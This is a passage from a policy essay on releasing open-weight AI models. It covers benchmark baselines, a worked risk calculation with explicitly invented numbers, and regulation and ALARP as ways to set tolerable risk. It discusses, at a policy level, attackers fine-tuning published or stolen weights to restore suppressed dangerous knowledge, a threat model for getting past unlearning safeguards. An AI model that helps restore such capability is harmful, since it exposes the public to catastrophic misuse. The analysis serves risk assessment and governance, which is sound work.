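The published comparisons make the conclusion plausible. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Inkling scored 87.2%, compared with 89.5% for GLM-5.2 and 91.1% for Kimi K2.6, both of which were already open. On a test of work in a computer terminal, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. But these tests measure general ability, and the model card gives no scores from the weapons tests. It also doesn't define "material", so a reader can't check how close the decision was. Wallace and colleagues gave readers more evidence by comparing their fine-tuned gpt-oss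 with named open models, test by test.

Thinking Machines did not claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from Inkling. It describes reducing dangerous capabilities through data curation or further training as an open research question.

The strongest objection to the Inkling standard is that small increases add up. Suppose the standard allows each new model to raise an attacker's chance of success by up to 2 percentage points over the best existing open model. Ten successive releases could then raise the chance from 10% to 30%, and each would pass because the baseline would include the releases before it. Tse and colleagues raise the same concern and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

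The baseline can rise suddenly, as it did with GLM-5.3. Z.AI reports that GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks on real vulnerabilities. In July, a model scoring 50 would have been a large step up from GLM-5.2, but after 28 August its developer could have truthfully said that it added nothing to what was already available.

Regulators could prevent this by freezing the baseline, for instance by comparing new models with those that were open on 1 January 2026. But then a developer might have to withhold a model even though attackers already had a better one, which the standard was meant to avoid. A more workable rule would let developers use the current baseline but limit how much all releases together may raise it in a year. Someone other than the developers would have to track the total.

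### A risk calculation

A developer can compare the four kinds of access with a simple inequality:

P(access) × P(recovery within budget) × harm ≤ tolerated level

P(access) is the yearly chance that a dangerous attacker gets this kind of access and keeps it long enough. P(recovery within budget) is the chance that the attacker then restores the capability within budget. Harm is the expected number of deaths if the attacker succeeds.

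All the numbers in this example are invented. The dangerous knowledge is only suppressed, so most attackers who can train the model will recover it. Each attacker who recovers it has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, so the expected harm is 10 deaths per such attacker. The tolerated level is 0.1 expected deaths per year.

| Access | P(access) | P(recovery) | Harm | Expected deaths per year | Within 0.1? |
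|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 50% | 1% | 10 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | 5% | 80% | 10 | 0.4 | No |
| Stolen weights | 1% | 80% | 10 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Published weights | 100% | 80% | 10 | 8 | No |

Even if the company offers no fine-tuning, the API model is exposed to both prompts and theft, which together come to 0.13, over the limit. A developer who assesses each route separately can miss this and judge the model acceptable. Halving the chance of theft would reduce the total to 0.09, so better security could make the suppressed model acceptable without further unlearning.

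Better security can't help with published weights, because P(access) is already 100%. The developer would have to reduce the chance of recovery from 80% to 1%. That is very hard to demonstrate. Even if 300 independent attackers, typical of those the developer is worried about, all tried and failed, this would only just support the claim with 95% confidence, since

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Relearning studies don't come close to this, because the runs in each study share the same testers, tools and ideas. The expected harm is probably also higher for published weights, since modified copies reach more people.

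Each of the three inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so their product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The inequality is therefore more useful for finding the assumption that decides the result than for reliably estimating deaths. For the API model, that assumption is the chance of theft, which a relearning test doesn't measure.

### Law and official guidance

Governments have not set a numerical limit either. Tse and colleagues (2026) report that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

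The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, helps developers comply with it. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of openly licensed models that pose a systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. Relearning tests would fit under the first two duties, and protection against theft would fit under the last.

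The code also treats someone who modifies a model as its legal provider if the changes significantly affect its capabilities or systemic risk. A person who restores dangerous knowledge to a published model and shares the result might therefore take on a developer's duties. This could influence companies that adapt models for sale, but it is unlikely to deter anonymous uploaders.

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework specifically for open-weight models. In August 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them.

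The United Kingdom had no dedicated rules for open-weight models in July 2025, though its AI Security Institute tests advanced models. The institute published advice on managing the risks of open-weight models that August, and Tse and colleagues draw on it for much of their guidance on staged release and tracing copies. China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to open and closed models but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. A Chinese standards committee has since called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses.

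A developer can follow all the official advice, run relearning tests, find that the knowledge comes back in an hour, and have no official threshold for judging whether that is too short. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### Who should set the limit

British safety regulation offers a way to decide how much recoverability is acceptable without setting a universal threshold. Under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues recommend the principle for frontier AI, partly because multiplying probability by severity breaks down when the harm could be human extinction. If the harm is effectively infinite, any probability above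 zero makes the risk unacceptable.

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the training compute. For a $100 million training run, that is under $1 million, which under ALARP a developer could hardly call grossly disproportionate to the risk of a biological attack. Retraining a finished model on filtered data would cost another $100 million, which might or might not be grossly disproportionate. A developer who skipped the filter could then argue that fixing the problem has become too expensive, so reviewers should consider what filtering would have cost before training.

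Keeping the weights private also reduces risk, but it gives up the benefits of publication. Tse and colleagues list these as independent audits, private use on local computers and less concentration of power among a few companies. Anyone using ALARP to justify publishing has to show that losing these benefits would be grossly disproportionate to the risk avoided. This is easier to show for a model whose dangerous knowledge takes 100,000 GPU-hours to recover than for one where it takes an hour.

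ALARP also needs an upper limit, because otherwise a developer could justify a very large risk on the grounds that reducing it would be very expensive. It fits the yellow zone of the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, where a risk is tolerable only with further measures, but someone still has to decide where the red zone begins.

The choice of limit can matter more than the choice of unlearning method. For an event that kills exactly 1,000 people, Buhl and colleagues' example limit of one chance in ten million per year equals 0.0001 expected deaths per year, a thousand times stricter than the invented limit of 0.1. The API model also fails this stricter limit, as does nearly any system whose safety depends on nobody stealing the weights.

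Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers need to decide together how much residual risk they will tolerate, and that a "risk owner" then accepts the risk or spends more to reduce it. For an AI model, the risk owner will usually be the developer. Developers know the system best, and few regulators could run a large relearning test themselves. But the developer earns the money from a release, while an epidemic could kill many people who never used the model and live in countries with no say over it.

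It makes more sense for a public authority to set the tolerated level and the assumptions about harm, for the developer to estimate access and recovery, and for independent testers to check those estimates. The authority should fix the limit before anyone runs the relearning attacks. Published weights cross borders within minutes, so even the strictest country can't protect itself alone. A limit for published weights would need agreement at least among the countries whose companies train the most capable models.
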